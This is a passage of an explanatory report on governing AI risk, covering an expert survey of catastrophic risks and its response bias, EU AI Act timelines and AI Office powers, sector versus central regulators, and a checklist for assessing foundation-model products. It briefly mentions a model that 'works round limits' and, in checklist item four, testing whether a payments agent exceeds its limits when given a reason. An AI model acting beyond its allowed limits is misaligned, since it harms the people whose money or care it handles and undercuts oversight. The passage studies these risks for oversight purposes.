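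The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies continued as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%.

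They then assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 risks still had a chance of at least 5%, and five had a chance above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

The experts considered finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security. They were particularly concerned about fraud, insecure AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care came a little lower. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) lists it fourth of five especially exposed sectors, ahead of education, but doesn't say whether the list is ranked. The experts typically rated health care 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. A hospital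 can check for most of these harms itself.

MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities. The risk categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them, and the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much they overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the other catastrophes happened only together with the one from dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%, the probability for dangerous capabilities alone.

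"Catastrophic" also covers very different events. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, as would a pandemic that killed a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. The 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, so it doesn't belong in the earlier comparison between clinical checks and controls on foundation models.

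A larger doubt is whether the people who took part represent experts in general. Some came through a public form that let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or a colleague nominated, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that asking people only about their own specialism may increase this effect.

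To see how much non-response could bias the result, suppose that 200 of 1,000 experts think a catastrophe has a 20% chance and the other 800 think it has a 2% chance. Their average is 5.6%. If half of the worried experts answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do, the average response will be 12%. The response rate would be 18%, close to the real survey's, and the bias alone would have raised the estimate above the 10% line. Nobody knows how different the real non-participants were, so the real bias could be much smaller.

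Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good track records do, as they did in the earlier forecasts of engineered pandemics. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the analysis.

The survey is more useful on responsibility than on probability. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. Self-selection could affect this result too, but it is consistent with the incidents, where only the developer or the evaluator could act. If the experts are right, supervising only hospitals and banks would leave out the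 companies best placed to reduce the largest risks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has put both framings into one law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

The sector framing appears in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as credit scoring that could deny somebody a loan and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and allow human oversight. Many of these duties resemble what ISO 14971 already requires of device makers or what bank supervisors expect of lending models.

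The catastrophic framing appears in the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its customers use it for. The provider has to test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; keep the model secure; and report serious incidents.

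The EU changed the timetable in 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
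| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Europe is enforcing its rules on models well before its rules on uses. Officials will be able to inspect the model inside a hospital's discharge assistant before the Act's high-risk duties apply to the assistant itself in August 2028. Until then, the assistant must still comply with medical device law if it counts as a medical device.

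Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow official standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

The delay drew criticism from people who wanted more than extra time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Moving a deadline doesn't make a demand easier to meet. But some delay was hard to avoid, because it would have been unreasonable to enforce detailed duties before companies had the standards that explain how to meet them.

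Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a credit-scoring system already on the market on 2 December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the product safer. It also makes unannounced model updates a legal question, because if the developer replaces the foundation model, a lender will need to know whether its old system now legally counts as a new one.

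The Act's classifications don't match the dangers of Model M's two products. The discharge assistant could well be a high-risk medical device. The payments agent almost certainly isn't high-risk under the Act, because it doesn't decide who gets credit and the Act's list doesn't include paying invoices. An examiner using the OCC's framework would probably rate the agent's risk as high because of the money it can move without approval. A European bank therefore can't use the Act's list to decide which of its systems need the closest assessment.

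### The EU's powers over models

The European Commission has sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and delegates the work to its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

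Under European Union rules for these evaluations, the Commission may require as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It may also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. These powers are formally stronger than the voluntary access that outside assessors have negotiated with OpenAI, but how well they work will depend on whether the AI Office has staff who know how to use them.

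The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office some responsibility for products. According to Orrick, the Office now exclusively supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its supervision doesn't normally extend to organisations that only use such a system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, a copy of the amended text. Two nearly identical assistants may therefore have different supervisors because one company built its own model and the other bought one.

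### Sector regulators, one AI regulator, or both

The first option is to leave all the work to sector regulators. They already have legal powers, inspectors and years of incident reports, and they know how a wrong dose or a wrongly refused loan harms people. Their rules also cover dangerous software whether or not it counts as AI. A regulator responsible only for AI would have had no reason to examine Knight Capital's trading software.

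But the FDA can't inspect a model because of what criminals might do with it, and a bank supervisor can't tell a developer to stop training. Leaving the work to sector regulators also wastes effort. If eight regulators each spent 300 staff-days examining Model M, they would use 2,400 answering many of the same questions. More likely, most of them would accept the developer's account without examining the model.

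A single AI regulator would avoid this duplication. It could hire some of the few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and notice when a hospital and a bank report the same odd behaviour. Developers would deal with one authority, which would make it harder for them to give different regulators different answers.

But such a regulator would also need to judge insulin doses, loan decisions and market abuse. The Bloomberg results show what can go wrong when general categories replace specialist ones. The boundaries would be awkward too, since an infusion pump might change regulators because its maker added a language model. And if one agency had to pay for both pathogen tests and loan audits, the dispute over whether concern about extinction distracts from present harm would become a yearly argument about its budget.

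Making sector regulators responsible for uses and a central body responsible for models gives each question to somebody who can answer it. The hospital and its regulator can find out that patients who need an interpreter get worse lists, and the central body can find out that Model M helps with cyberattacks or works round limits. The EU has already adopted a version of this arrangement, which also fits the Delphi panel's view of who is responsible.

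Its main weakness is the handover between authorities. Suppose an update to Model M raises the number of seriously wrong medication lists at the hospital from 60 to 120 a year. The hospital tells the tool's supplier, the supplier tells the device regulator, and the regulator tells the central body, which can make the developer explain the change. If these steps take ten weeks, about 12 more patients at that hospital will go home with a seriously wrong list. If 100 similar hospitals use the tool, the number is about 1,150. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* provides for part of this chain by letting national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help with their own work, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

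Authorities can still miss a failure that affects many institutions at once. A central body that tests models may not know that twenty hospitals have cut staff because they rely on the same model, and each hospital's regulator may know about only one product. Finance has committees that look at the whole system, but health care mostly doesn't.

Even so, dividing the work is the best of the three arrangements, because its weaknesses are easier to repair. Governments can require authorities to share incident reports within days and assign someone to record which essential services depend on which models. It would be much harder to equip a bank supervisor to assess pathogens, or to build a single agency that understands every sector. A small country with too few specialists to staff a central body could reasonably rely on another country's model evaluations instead, while keeping its own sector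 regulators.

### A checklist for judging an assessment

Whoever the regulator is, a hospital or bank still has to decide whether a particular assessment is good enough. These questions apply to an assessment of any system built on a foundation model:

1. **What does it cover?** It should name the use, the users and the people affected, and state which uses the assessor left out.
2. **What did the assessor test?** Results for the foundation model alone are not enough. The test should include the finished product, the software around it and the people who check its output.
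3. **Who does worse than the average?** There should be results for each important group, and enough cases to detect the harm in question.
4. **What can the system do without approval?** The assessor should estimate how much damage it could do before somebody stops it, and should have tried giving it a reason to exceed its limits.
5. **What happens when the model changes?** Somebody must have a duty to announce the change, and the hospital or bank must know which tests it will repeat.
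6. **Who else depends on the same model or cloud service?** A backup plan is weak if every other customer has the same one.
7. **What did the developer test for?** The assessment should state which dangerous capabilities the developer examined, how much harm it counted as catastrophic, and what outside evaluators were able to check.
8. **What result would have stopped the launch?** The assessor should have set that limit beforehand, and somebody independent should have had the power to enforce it.

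How much each question matters depends on the product. For a score that shows a doctor a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, most of the effort should go into the second and third. For a payments agent, the fourth could easily matter more than all the others.

A small hospital can't answer the seventh question by itself, and nobody should expect it to run tests for biological weapons. It can read what the developer and any outside evaluators have published, ask the supplier about the gaps, and write "unknown" where it gets no answer. "Unknown" is much better than "not applicable" because a later assessor will know that nobody has checked.
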